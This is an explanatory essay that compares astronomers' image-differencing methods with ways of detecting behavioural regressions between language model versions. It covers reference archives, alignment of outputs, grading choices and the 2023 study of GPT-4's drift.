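# Astronomical image differencing as a method for detecting behavioural regressions between AI model versions

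## What image differencing is, and what it would mean to subtract two model versions

Astronomers use image differencing, or difference image analysis, to find things in the sky that change. They take a new image of a patch of sky, subtract an older image of the same patch, and search the remainder for transients, which are sources that appear, fade or change brightness between the two images. They find supernovae, variable stars and asteroids this way. *STDWeb* (2024), a paper on a web tool for such searches, describes subtraction as the current de facto standard.

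Companies that build language models have a similar problem. They replace one version of a model with the next, sometimes within a few months, and want to know where the new one behaves worse. Average test scores usually go up, but developers can learn little from them about individual cases. They could adapt the astronomers' method by keeping the old version's answers to a fixed list of prompts, giving the new version the same prompts, subtracting one set of answers from the other, and examining what remains. Whether this could reliably flag harmful changes depends on how much of the astronomers' procedure also works for language models.

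### Why astronomers subtract

Almost everything in an astronomical image was already there last month and looked the same. The few things that changed are often faint and often overlap something bright. Suppose the core of a galaxy contributes 5,000 units of light to one pixel and a new supernova adds 300. The pixel's value is now 5,300, but other pixels in the same galaxy range from 4,000 to 6,000, so nobody would spot the supernova from the new image alone. Subtracting the old image leaves 300 in that pixel and values near zero around it.

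For this to work, the two images must match in position and brightness scale. *A pixel-level model for event discovery in time-domain imaging* (2017) includes this condition in its definition of the method and credits the first attempt to Tomaney and Crotts in 1996. Two years later, Alard and Lupton published an algorithm that the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile, still uses daily. *The LSST Science Pipelines Software* (AlSayyad, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) gives an overview of the observatory's software, which does the following.

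1. Reference: it stacks many earlier exposures of the field into one reference image (astronomers also say "template"), leaving out pixels that disagree badly with the other exposures.
2. Registration: it warps the reference image onto the pixel grid of the new image, so that each star falls on the same pixels in both.
3. PSF matching: because air and optics blur every exposure differently, it fits a matching kernel, a blurring function that gives a point of light the same shape (the point spread function, or PSF) in both images.
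4. Subtraction: it takes the matched reference image away from the new image, pixel by pixel, which leaves the difference image.
5. Detection: it searches the difference image for peaks and troughs that stand out from the noise.
6. Vetting: it discards detections that look like artefacts, such as satellite streaks, and a trained classifier gives each of the others a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be real.

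Rubin Observatory sets the detection threshold at five times the noise. Vetting is necessary because the matching is never perfect. The observatory's documentation page for data users, *Difference image analysis (DIA)*, warns them to expect some spurious sources for this reason.

A difference image contains no information that was not already in the two images used to make it. *Transformer-Based Neural Network for Transient Detection without Image Subtraction* (2025) makes this point by citing earlier work, in which a neural network classified supernova candidates with 96.1% accuracy when it had the difference image and 91.1% when it had only the other two. Subtraction helps astronomers because it makes changes easier to find. The same would hold for language models, and subtracting one version's answers from the other's would not reveal a change that left no trace in either set.

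Rubin Observatory now runs this search on a very large scale. On the night of 24 February 2026 it sent out its first public alerts, about 800,000 of them, each a notice that something in the sky had changed. It expects to send up to seven million a night eventually, each within two minutes of the exposure. The official start of its ten-year survey was announced on 30 June 2026. The telescope takes an image about every 40 seconds and will return to each point of the southern sky about 800 times, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026).

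Detected changes take up a very small part of each image. Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) lists 23,301 good detections from 17 processed images, an average of about 1,370 per image. The camera has 3.2 billion pixels, so even if every detection covered 100 of them, the changed part of an image would be about 0.004%.

### Versions, runs and grades

A language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and continues it one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score $\ell_i$ for every possible next token $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

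$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

The software that runs the model then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random with these probabilities. Whoever runs the model sets the temperature, $T$. If there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the first is drawn 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score. At any higher temperature, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

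A version is a particular set of learned parameters with its own name. For example, Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, and studies of updates often use the smaller models from both releases. To compare versions, a tester needs a prompt set, which is a fixed list of inputs given to both versions, and a grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of performance. It can be a line of code that checks for the right number, another language model with a list of criteria, or a person. Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial and advises running several, because a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. A model that passes a task 75% of the time will pass three trials in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

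With grades in hand, regression has an exact definition, at least for questions that have right answers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, write $c_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $c_{\text{new}}(x)$ for the grades of the two versions on prompt $x$, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A prompt with $c_{\text{old}} = 1$ and $c_{\text{new}} = 0$ is a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version loses:

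$$\text{NFR} = \Pr[c_{\text{new}} = 0 \mid c_{\text{old}} = 1]$$

In image differencing terms, this is the subtraction $c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}}$ on every prompt, which gives 0 where nothing changed, +1 for an improvement and −1 for a loss. Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 prompts right and the new one gets 820. Comparing averages shows only a two-point gain, which could be made up of 60 improvements and 40 losses. Those losses would be a negative flip rate of 5%, since the old version got 800 prompts right. Similarly, the total light in two photographs of the sky could be almost the same even if one star had vanished and another had brightened.

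The direction of subtraction matters too, although reversing it only changes the sign of each flip. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that judge whether a document answers a search query, and defines a regression as any strict loss of a capability that the earlier model had. With one of its prompts, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 loses 6.7% of what Llama 3 got right. Moving back from 3.1 to 3, as a company might do to save money, loses 21.8% of what 3.1 got right.

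Most changes between model versions are not regressions, and many are the reason for the update. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, points out that the traditional way of generating regression tests reports every difference in behaviour as a possible fault, which is impractical when most changes to a program are meant to alter its behaviour. With language models, even a lower grade may not mean worse behaviour. In an example from Anthropic's guide, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight. It failed the test as written but came up with a better solution for the customer. To call a change a behavioural regression, someone therefore has to state a standard by which the change is for the worse. A new version that writes shorter paragraphs has regressed only if the standard counts shorter paragraphs as worse.

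### The correspondence

No published work seems to apply astronomical differencing to model versions by name. The comparison below is built from two separate literatures, neither of which shows that it is valid.

Similar methods exist for language models. *Alteron* (2026) presents a tool that works in much the same way, though it tests text classifiers, not models that generate text. Its developers ran four successive versions of a classifier on one fixed test set, stored the outputs as snapshots and compared each version with the one before. Out of 81 comparisons, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Some came from retraining that had raised accuracy. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) uses a method from clinical psychology that divides the change in each question's score by its noise, much as an astronomer would with a pixel. In model diffing,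 an automated agent questions two models and looks for systematic differences, as in *building and evaluating model diffing agents*.

| In astronomy | For two model versions | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Field: the patch of sky in both images | Prompt set: the inputs that both versions receive | Someone chose the prompts |
| Pixel: the light from one spot | Graded output: the score on one prompt | Pixels have neighbours, prompts do not |
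| PSF: the blur on every point of light in an image | Overall style: the length, format and tone that run through a version's answers | Astronomers can measure a PSF from stars; style has no agreed formula |
| Photon noise: random variation in how much light arrives | Sampling noise: random variation in which tokens the software draws | Photon noise follows from brightness; sampling noise differs by prompt and temperature |
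| Transient: a source that changed | Behavioural regression: behaviour that got worse | A transient is any change at all |

Photon noise arises because photons arrive at random. If a star delivers 10,000 photons per exposure on average, the count will typically differ from that by about 100 (the square root), even if the star hasn't changed. An unchanged model sampled at a temperature above zero similarly varies from run to run. Averaging over more photons or more runs reduces the noise.

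The analogy probably loses the most in the row about pixels. The PSF spreads a real point of light over several pixels in a known shape, so a single bright pixel with dark neighbours is more likely a cosmic ray hitting the detector than a star. A flip on a single prompt has no such shape to check, so a tester who wants neighbouring prompts has to write them, for example by rewording each prompt in several ways and seeing whether the flip persists. *Alteron* does something like this when it runs each classifier on altered copies of its test inputs.

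### Two assumptions

The analogy depends on most of the scene being unchanged, so that the differences left after subtraction are few enough to inspect. Astronomers also use the unchanged stars to work out how the two images differ in position, brightness scale and blur. If most of the stars had changed, astronomers could not distinguish a change in the sky from a change in the telescope.

The assumption is very safe for the sky, as the Rubin figures show, but much shakier for language models. Cacioli put 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and did the same with two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. More than the noise could explain, results changed on 21% of the questions between the Llama versions and 28% between the Qwen versions. Comparing these figures with 0.004% is crude, because questions are not pixels, but the gap is enormous. Over half the questions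 in each pair could not show a change, because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Without those questions, the share that changed rises to 86% for Qwen. For Llama the paper gives both 45% and 62%, and its counts do not agree with each other. The study covers only two pairs of small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, but the share of questions that stays unchanged seems to depend partly on which prompts the tester picks.

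The analogy also needs the two records to share coordinates, so that each part of one is subtracted from the matching part of the other. In astronomy, software matches the stars in an image to a catalogue and works out which point of the sky each pixel shows. A prompt set partly provides shared coordinates for model versions, because the old and new answers to the same prompt can be paired. But the parts of those answers have no shared coordinates. The old version may have put the crucial fact in its first sentence and the new one in a table at the end.

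Even the tokens may differ between versions. Sheng and Lu compare versions token by token, which works only if each token number stands for the same text in both. It does for the Qwen and Gemma pairs they study and for Llama 3 and 3.1. Mistral version 0.3 added 768 tokens at the end of the list, which they could mask out. The whole vocabulary changed between Llama 2 and Llama 3, so token-level comparison doesn't work for that pair.

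This is why the table pairs a pixel with a graded output rather than a word. One grader can score two very different answers on the same scale, but the grade leaves out much of what the answers contain. On one set of school mathematics problems, Sheng and Lu grade only the final number, which makes all the old and new answers directly comparable but ignores the reasoning behind them.

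## Making the reference: stacked archival images and archived model outputs

Subtracting one image from another removes the light they share, but it makes the noise worse. Suppose each exposure of a field has random noise of size $\sigma$ in every pixel. An astronomer who averages $m$ exposures to make the reference image brings its noise down to $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. The noise in the new image is independent of that, so the two variances (the squares of the noise) add up, and the difference image has noise

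$$\sigma_{\text{diff}} = \sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{m}}$$

The noise in the difference image is 1.41σ with a single old exposure as the reference, 1.05σ with ten exposures, and 1.005σ with a hundred. It never falls below σ, because the new image is a single exposure.

The gain can decide whether astronomers find something. In the earlier example, a supernova added 300 units of light to one pixel. If σ is 50 and the detection threshold is five times the noise, the threshold is 354 units with a one-exposure reference and 262 units with a ten-exposure one, so only the deeper reference reveals the supernova. (Real detection software also uses the light in neighbouring pixels, which lowers both thresholds.)

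### How astronomers stack exposures

Some exposures are sharper or clearer than others, so a plain average is not the best way to combine them. Zackay, Ofek and Gal-Yam (2016) derive the best way in *Proper Image Subtraction*. They first filter each exposure with its own PSF, replacing each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, with weights that follow the shape of that exposure's blur. They then multiply each exposure by its flux zero point, which is the signal that a star of a given brightness produces in that exposure, and divide it by its noise variance. The zero point depends on the exposure time, the clouds and the instrument. Finally, they add the exposures together and rescale the sum so that fine and coarse detail are equally noisy.

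If thin cloud halves the light in one exposure but leaves the noise unchanged, that exposure gets half the weight of a clear one. Because its stars are also half as bright, it adds only a quarter as much to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. A poor exposure therefore still helps a little, so there is no need to discard it. Zackay and his co-authors prove that their stack keeps all the information in the separate exposures that is relevant to the subtraction. The proof assumes well-aligned images, known PSFs and noise mainly from the sky background.

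Rubin Observatory builds its reference more simply. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (Acero-Cuellar, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used for the observatory's first public data, which came from a small test camera in late 2024. For each patch of sky, the software picks the sharpest third of the exposures, or the sharpest twelve if a third is fewer than twelve. It then averages them, giving noisier exposures less weight. Discarding so many exposures makes sense because the observatory's subtraction method belongs to a family that, as Zackay and colleagues point out, works poorly when the reference is blurrier than the new image. It also adds little noise. With 36 equally good exposures, averaging twelve gives a difference image with noise of 1.04σ, compared with 1.01σ for averaging all 36.

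Before stacking, the software masks satellite trails and other artifacts. It subtracts a typical image of the patch from each exposure and looks for features that appear in only a few exposures. With twelve exposures, it masks features that appear in one or two and keeps those that appear in three or more. This removes satellites very well, but a supernova can shine for weeks, so it can easily appear in three exposures and be kept.

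### When the reference is missing, contaminated or borrowed

Without a reference image, there is nothing to subtract from a new image, however good the new one is. Rubin Observatory photographed the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS on 24 June 2025, a week before the ATLAS survey discovered it. *The Rubin Observatory Target-of-Opportunity System in the First Year of Operations* (MacBride, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that a lack of reference images for that part of the sky prevented an earlier analysis. *Tuning the Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST) Observing Strategy* (2023), a paper on planning Rubin's ten-year survey for solar system research, warned that if the observatory made no references in the first year, astronomers would discover that year's events six months to a year late.

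The observatory therefore makes references bit by bit as images come in. It will continue until references from its regular data releases cover the whole sky, according to *Rubin Observatory Plans for an Early Science Program* (Guy, AlSayyad and colleagues, 2020, last revised July 2026). A second paper titled *Tuning the Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST) Observing Strategy* (2024) suggested setting aside some of the first year's observing time for building references.

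References made in a hurry are more likely to contain the object astronomers are looking for. If a supernova adds 300 units to the new image and 200 to the reference, the difference image has only 100. If its brightness is the same in both images, the difference is zero and the supernova is invisible. After it fades, the difference image has a dark hole in its place.

In *Enabling Early Transient Discovery in LSST via Difference Imaging with DECam* (2025), Dong, de Soto and colleagues looked for such cases in Rubin's first public data, where the reference and the new images come from the same few weeks. Their software, SLIDE, replaces Rubin's references with images of the same fields taken between 2013 and 2019 by the Dark Energy Camera, on a four-metre telescope in Chile. A supernova from 2024 cannot be in those images. SLIDE downloads the old stack, places it on Rubin's pixel grid, measures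 its PSF from catalogued stars and subtracts it using the method of Zackay and his co-authors.

The known transient AT 2024ahzi was already visible in Rubin's reference images, which made the published measurements of its brightness unreliable. With the older references, SLIDE gave a brightness that agreed with another survey's measurements, though that survey also used the Dark Energy Camera. Dong and colleagues then searched 55 exposures of two fields. After automatic filtering and inspection by eye, they had 39 candidates, 29 of them new. For 12 of the 29, Rubin's own catalogue had no entry with at least two detections. They consider contaminated references the likely cause but did not test this for each candidate. They expect contamination to matter most for slowly changing transients, such as unusually bright supernovae that last many months. Fast transients should still be detected,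 but with the wrong brightness.

Borrowing a reference from another instrument has its own drawbacks. Some stars move noticeably across the sky in five or ten years, so they no longer line up with their positions in an older reference and leave residue in the difference image. SLIDE ignores everything close to such stars, so it would miss a real transient there.

MacBride and colleagues had more trouble with references borrowed from the Dark Energy Camera. Their team interrupts Rubin's normal survey for urgent events, and in 2025 it twice searched for light from possible sources of gravitational waves. In the November search, the team traced patterned artefacts, which contaminated many of the detections, to the way the references had been made. In the July search, the software produced about 25,000 candidates per exposure, far more than people could check, and the team turned to candidates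 that other groups had already reported. The main problem seems to have been poor registration in a crowded field near the plane of the Milky Way. But the team also had no other Rubin images of the field, so it could not check whether a candidate brightened or faded over time.

### What to archive from a model

For a language model, the counterpart of a reference image is a set of archived outputs: the old version's answers to the prompt set, together with the settings that produced them. Someone has to collect these while the old version still runs. A usable archive contains:

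- several answers to each prompt, as full text and not only as grades;
- the exact prompts, including the system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a company puts before the user's message;
- the exact name of the version, and the sampling settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer;
- the software and hardware that ran the model, since small differences in rounding can tip a close choice between two tokens, even at temperature 0;
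- the version of the grader, and its instructions if it is a language model.

If the tester leaves one of these out, the archive may become a borrowed reference. For example, a tester might compare a new version with scores that another laboratory obtained for the old one with a different system prompt. Some of the difference would then come from the system prompt, and the tester could not tell how much.

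Testers can easily overlook a change in the grader. If a company updates the language model that grades the answers, scores can fall even when the new version of the tested model gives the same answers as the old one. The tester can fix this by regrading the old answers with the new grader, but only if the archive contains the text of those answers.

Testers should not copy the astronomers' masking step. A satellite trail is not part of the sky, so removing it makes the reference more accurate. But if a model gives dangerous medical advice in one answer out of 50, that answer is part of its behaviour. Rubin's rule would mask a feature that appeared in only one of 50 exposures, and a tester who kept only the most common answer to each prompt would likewise delete the dangerous one. If the new version then gave the dangerous advice in ten answers out of 50, the tester would not know whether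 the old version had ever given it.

### Stored answers and stored weights

Even a very good archive can't replace the old model's weights, the learned parameters needed to run it again. Suppose a new version gets a question about a drug dose wrong, and the tester gives it 50 similar questions to find out whether it has become worse at doses in general. The archive has no answers to these questions because nobody had thought of them when the old version was running, so the reference is missing again. With the weights, the tester can put the questions to the old version right away, and can run both versions on the same software.

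A company that builds models can keep the weights of every version, but its customers usually can't, because they use the model over the internet and never have a copy. Once the provider retires a version, customers can't get any more answers from it and have only the ones they stored.

Astronomers cannot photograph last year's sky again, but they can keep adding exposures to a reference because most of the sky hasn't changed. A tester who has the old model's weights is better off than an astronomer, since the model still behaves as it did on the day of its release, but one who has only stored text is worse off because they cannot add any more answers.

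### How many answers to store

The formula for stacked exposures has a close relative for graded answers. If a version passes a prompt with probability $p$, each grade is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Suppose the update changed nothing, and the tester averages $m$ old grades and $n$ new ones. The difference between the two averages then has variance

$$p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

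For a pass rate of 0.7, this gives the following standard deviations.

| Old answers ($m$) | New answers ($n$) | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.06 |

Suppose an update lowers the pass rate on this prompt from 0.7 to 0.4. With one answer from each version, the drop of 0.3 is less than half the standard deviation, and the tester has almost no chance of recognising it. With 100 old answers and 10 new ones, the drop is about twice the standard deviation. Adding more old answers would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard deviation from 0.152 to 0.145. Most of the remaining noise comes from the ten new answers, just as it comes from the single new exposure in astronomy.

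Storing many old answers still makes sense, since a company pays for them once and can use them at every later release. They also take up little space, as a hundred 500-word answers to each of 1,000 prompts come to 50 million words, or roughly 300 megabytes.

This matters only if the tester wants to know which prompts changed. The average difference between versions over 1,000 prompts like this one has a standard deviation of about 0.02, even with one answer per prompt from each version.

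### Alteron's archive

*Alteron*, the classifier-testing tool described earlier, keeps a small archive of this kind. Its developers, at the University of Dhaka, start with sentences whose correct labels they know. They use a fixed rule to make an altered copy of each sentence and to determine what should happen to its label. A typing error or an extra space should leave the label unchanged, and adding a negation to a film review should reverse it.

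The tool saves these pairs with a hash, a fingerprint computed from the files' contents that no longer matches if anyone edits even one character. For each version of the classifier, it stores a snapshot of the predicted labels, the classifier's confidence and whether each altered copy had the expected effect. To compare two versions, it uses only the pairs whose original sentence both versions label correctly. It flags a regression if the share of altered copies with the expected effect falls by more than a set amount.

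All 16 regressions flagged in the 81 comparisons involved superficial changes to the text (spaces, capitals or typing errors). In one case, a classifier had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Retraining raised its accuracy from 46% to 73%, but on 7,513 pairs with extra spaces, the share that kept the right label fell from 69% to 45%.

This pilot had several limitations. The classifier was small and of an older type that normally gives the same label every time, so one snapshot per version was enough, but it would not be enough for a language model. The developers had no independent list of real regressions, so nobody knows how many of the 16 flags were false alarms or how many regressions the tool missed. The rule about correct originals also excluded 54% of the originals in the retraining example, because the old version had mislabelled them.

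The tool also replaces its reference often. Whenever a team accepts a new version, that version's snapshot becomes the baseline for the next comparison.

### Fixed and rolling references

A rolling reference, which moves forward with each release, can hide a slow decline. Suppose each release scores one point lower than the last, and the company has set an alarm for any loss of more than three points. If the company compares each release only with its predecessor, the alarm never goes off, even after twenty releases and a total loss of twenty points. With a fixed reference, the company compares every release with the original version, so the alarm goes off at the fourth release, when the loss reaches four points.

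Medical statisticians call this slow decline bio-creep. They know it from drug trials, where each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it in diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They measured the share of sick patients the software detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

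In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Each update was acceptable compared with the one before, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the approval rule used the last approved version as its reference, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start.

A fixed reference fails when a model first gets better and then gets worse. Suppose the original version scored 70, later versions climbed to 80 and the newest has dropped to 72. The newest version is still two points above the original, but users will notice that it is eight points below its predecessor. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better. The rule that compared everything with the first version did worst, and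 the rolling rule gave the best average performance.

Intended changes also accumulate when the reference stays fixed. If each release deliberately changes behaviour on a random 5% of prompts, about 40% will have changed after ten releases (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A tester would have to search all of those for harmful changes. Astronomers have a milder form of this problem with old references, because the stars have had more time to move.

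Feng and his co-authors propose comparing each update with every version approved so far and rejecting it if it fails any of the comparisons. In the examples above, this would catch both the slow decline and the drop from 80 to 72. For language models, this takes little compute if someone has kept the outputs of all the old versions. *Alteron*'s snapshots are ordinary files, so a team that kept them could compare the fourth version with the first without running either again.

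More comparisons mean more chances of an error, so the proposal also limits the expected number of bad approvals over a given period. That guarantee probably does not carry over to a fixed prompt set, because it relies on testing with newly collected patient data. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that guarantees of this type hold only if the data do not shift over time. A company that uses the same prompts for years has no new data, and the prompts may leak into the training of later versions.

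None of these choices helps detect a fault that was already present in the first archived version. If the original model agreed with a user's false claim about vaccines and every later version does the same, the difference is zero whichever version serves as the reference. A difference would appear only when a release fixed the fault, and it would count as an improvement. To find such a fault earlier, the tester has to grade the answers directly against a stated standard.

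## Registration: lining up stars and lining up answers

A telescope never points in exactly the same direction twice, so the stars land on slightly different pixels in each exposure. The camera may also have turned a little. Registration corrects for this by finding where each point in one image falls in the other.

Alard and Lupton, in *A Method for Optimal Image Subtraction*, do it in two steps. They first take 500 stars in each image and fit a formula that turns positions in one image into positions in the other. The formula is a polynomial in two dimensions. One of the second degree, for example, gives the new horizontal position as

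$$x' = a_0 + a_1x + a_2y + a_3x^2 + a_4xy + a_5y^2$$

and a second formula of the same kind gives the vertical position. The term $a_0$ is a plain shift, the next two terms handle rotation and scale, and the rest handle distortion. Because there are far more stars than coefficients, errors in the positions of single stars mostly average out. If each position is off by a tenth of a pixel at random, 500 stars determine a plain shift to within about 0.005 pixels.

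The second step is resampling. The formula usually gives a position between pixels, such as column 210.37, so the software must estimate the brightness there. Alard and Lupton do this with bicubic splines, which are smooth curves drawn through the surrounding pixel values. Both images then share one grid, and the astronomers can fit the matching kernel.

### What a misaligned star leaves behind

Suppose a star puts 100 counts into a single pixel, and registration is off by one pixel. A row of four pixels has the values 0, 100, 0, 0 in the reference image and 0, 0, 100, 0 in the new image, so the difference image has 0, −100, +100, 0. This trough and peak are together called a dipole. They sum to zero because the star's brightness hasn't changed, but each is as strong as the star.

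Real errors are usually much smaller than a pixel, and real stars are blurred. If the blur has the shape of a bell curve with width $\alpha$ and the star shifts by a small distance $\delta$, the largest residual, as a fraction of the star's peak brightness, is

$$\frac{\delta}{\alpha}\,e^{-1/2}$$

The largest residual occurs at distance $\alpha$ from the star's centre, where the curve is steepest. Alard and Lupton used this formula to explain residuals in their own images. Turbulent air moves stars by different amounts in different parts of an image, and they estimated the typical movement at 0.011 arcseconds for a 128-second exposure. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Their stars were about one arcsecond across, which makes $\alpha$ 0.424 arcseconds, so the residual can reach 1.6% of a star's peak.

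Whether 1.6% matters depends on the star's brightness. If a star has 100,000 photons in its peak pixel, the residual is about 1,600 photons, or 4.5 times the photon noise at that spot when the reference is a single exposure. For a star a hundred times fainter, the residual is 16 photons, less than half the noise. Alard and Lupton found these residuals around fewer than 1% of the visible stars, all of them bright. The positive and negative parts of the residuals were equal, even for stars that showed no sign of varying.

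Software can often recognise a registration error by its shape, because it leaves both a positive and a negative peak, while a supernova leaves only one peak. Rubin Observatory's software fits a detection with both peaks as a dipole, a source that has moved by less than the width of the PSF. The observatory tells its users that very bright sources produce dipoles even when they have barely moved, and that these do not mean the calibration has failed. A dipole can also come from a star that really did move between the two images.

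In the simulations in *A pixel-level model for event discovery in time-domain imaging*, difference images got much worse as the pointing shifted further, especially around bright stars. When the camera rotated, the corners were affected most because they had moved furthest.

Later steps can correct some alignment errors. *Image Subtraction in Fourier Space* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a matching kernel in which every pixel can take any value. The kernel can shift light as well as blur it, so it can correct an alignment error smaller than a pixel. But this flexibility also makes it more likely to fit the noise.

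### The coordinates of an answer

The prompt identifier pairs each old answer with its new one exactly, but it does not line up their contents. If the old version replied "42" and the new one replies "The answer is 42.", a tester can line up the two replies in at least four ways.

| What the tester compares | Result for this pair | What cancels | What stays hidden | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
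| Tokens, position by position | Every position differs | Only identical text in identical places | Nothing in the text | One added word shifts everything after it |
| Extracted final answers | 0 | Wording, length and reasoning | Bad reasoning, or harmful remarks around the answer | The extraction rule finds the wrong text, or none |
| Embeddings | Probably small, but not 0 | Much of the rewording | Small edits that matter, such as a misplaced decimal point | Someone updates the embedding model |
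| Graded attributes | 0 for correctness, −1 for "number only" | Whatever the standard ignores | Whatever the standard ignores | The grader is inconsistent |

Comparing tokens position by position gives the closest parallel to a misaligned star. If the old answer has "42" at the start and the new one has it near the end, the subtraction shows one 42 disappearing and another appearing. Programmers avoid this with file-comparison tools, which first match stretches of text and then report only additions and removals. This works well after light editing, but when a model has rewritten the whole answer, there is little left to match, as with two images that have hardly any stars in common.

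One simple and common extraction rule takes the last number in the answer, which gives 42 for both versions here. If the new version had written "The answer is 42, as shown in step 3", the rule would have returned 3 and recorded a loss.

An embedding is a list of several hundred or more numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester can compare two answers by subtracting one embedding from the other or measuring the angle between them. This needs no extraction rule and works for free text, but the size of the difference is a poor guide to its importance. For example, advice to take 5 milligrams of a drug and advice to take 50 may well have nearly the same embedding, because the wording is almost identical.

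Grading is the most flexible option, because the tester can choose attributes that match the harm in question, such as whether an answer refuses a request or recommends an unsafe dose. It also moves the alignment problem into the grader. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes an experiment by Leiter and Eger, who tried more than 720 prompt templates for language models that grade translations and summaries. Changing only the range of numbers the grader could answer with could strongly affect the rankings, so even a small change to the grader's instructions is a reason to regrade the archived answers.

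### The 2023 study of ChatGPT's drift

By the summer of 2023, many GPT-4 users were convinced that the model had got worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied having degraded it. That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) appeared to prove the users right. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5 on the same prompts, using versions that OpenAI still offered to programmers.

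GPT-4 identified prime numbers with 97.6% accuracy in March and 2.4% in June. The share of its programs that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on primes rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Journalists wrote headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They therefore tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 so that no model could tell from the last digit that a number was composite. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that these numbers were prime, and the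 June version nearly always answered that they were not. For GPT-3.5 it was the reverse. They concluded that all four versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

When asked about 19,997, the March version had seemed to reason by listing every prime up to 139 as a possible divisor, but it did no division before stating that none of them worked. Kapoor later suggested to Scientific American that OpenAI might have trained the model further on data with fewer primes, which would have changed its default answer. This was speculation, because nobody outside the company knew what had changed.

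More broadly, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability, which is what a model can do with a suitable prompt, from behaviour, which is what it does with a particular one. They saw no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability. They also objected that the newer version lost marks in the programming test for adding text around its code, which they took to be an attempt to be more helpful.

Chen and his co-authors responded in a revised version that autumn. They added 500 composite numbers, regraded the programs after removing everything that was not code, and added new tests. In one, the model had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) The main results for GPT-4 were as follows.

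| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers only | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 |
| Composite numbers only | 70.4% | 99.8% | +29.4 |
| Both together | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |
| Programs exactly as returned | 52% | 10% | −42 |
| Programs after removing other text | 52% | 70% | +18 |
| Happy numbers, with a request to think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% | −48.4 |
| Happy numbers, without that request | 27.0% | 32.0% | +5.0 |

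With composites included, the drop in accuracy on the prime test is about a third of its original size. The June version's 51.1% is almost what a model would get by answering "no" every time. But the March version's 70.4% on composites looks too high to fit either a model that always answered "yes" or Narayanan and Kapoor's result. The results probably disagree because the new set contained numbers such as 16,450 and 9,175, which are easy to recognize as composite, and Narayanan and Kapoor had removed all such numbers from theirs.

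The happy numbers make a better test, because the right answer could be anything from zero to four and no fixed guess could score 83.6%. Here the March version evidently could do something that the June version did not. The last row of the table shows that the June version was slightly ahead without the request to think step by step. With the request, the March version wrote out its working, averaging about 2,160 characters, while the June version wrote about ten characters and usually answered 0 or 1. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the June version not following one instruction. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) maintained that the capability was still there and needed only a slightly different prompt.

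The change of grading turned the programs' 42-point loss into an 18-point gain. The June version had put three backquotes and the word "python" before its code and more backquotes after it, probably so that a chat window would display it neatly, and the testing website rejected the result. With only 50 problems, the percentages are rough, but the June version got 35 programs right and the earlier version 26, which is hardly evidence of decline. Chen and colleagues accepted that the code had improved but still called the formatting a problematic change, because the user had asked for code only and software that expects bare code would stop working.

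I would be wrong to treat either grade as the true one.

A person reading the code cares about correctness, but a program running it also depends on the exact format. A tester can record both by grading every answer twice, once strictly and once after removing harmless formatting. If only the strict grade falls, a format change is the likely cause.

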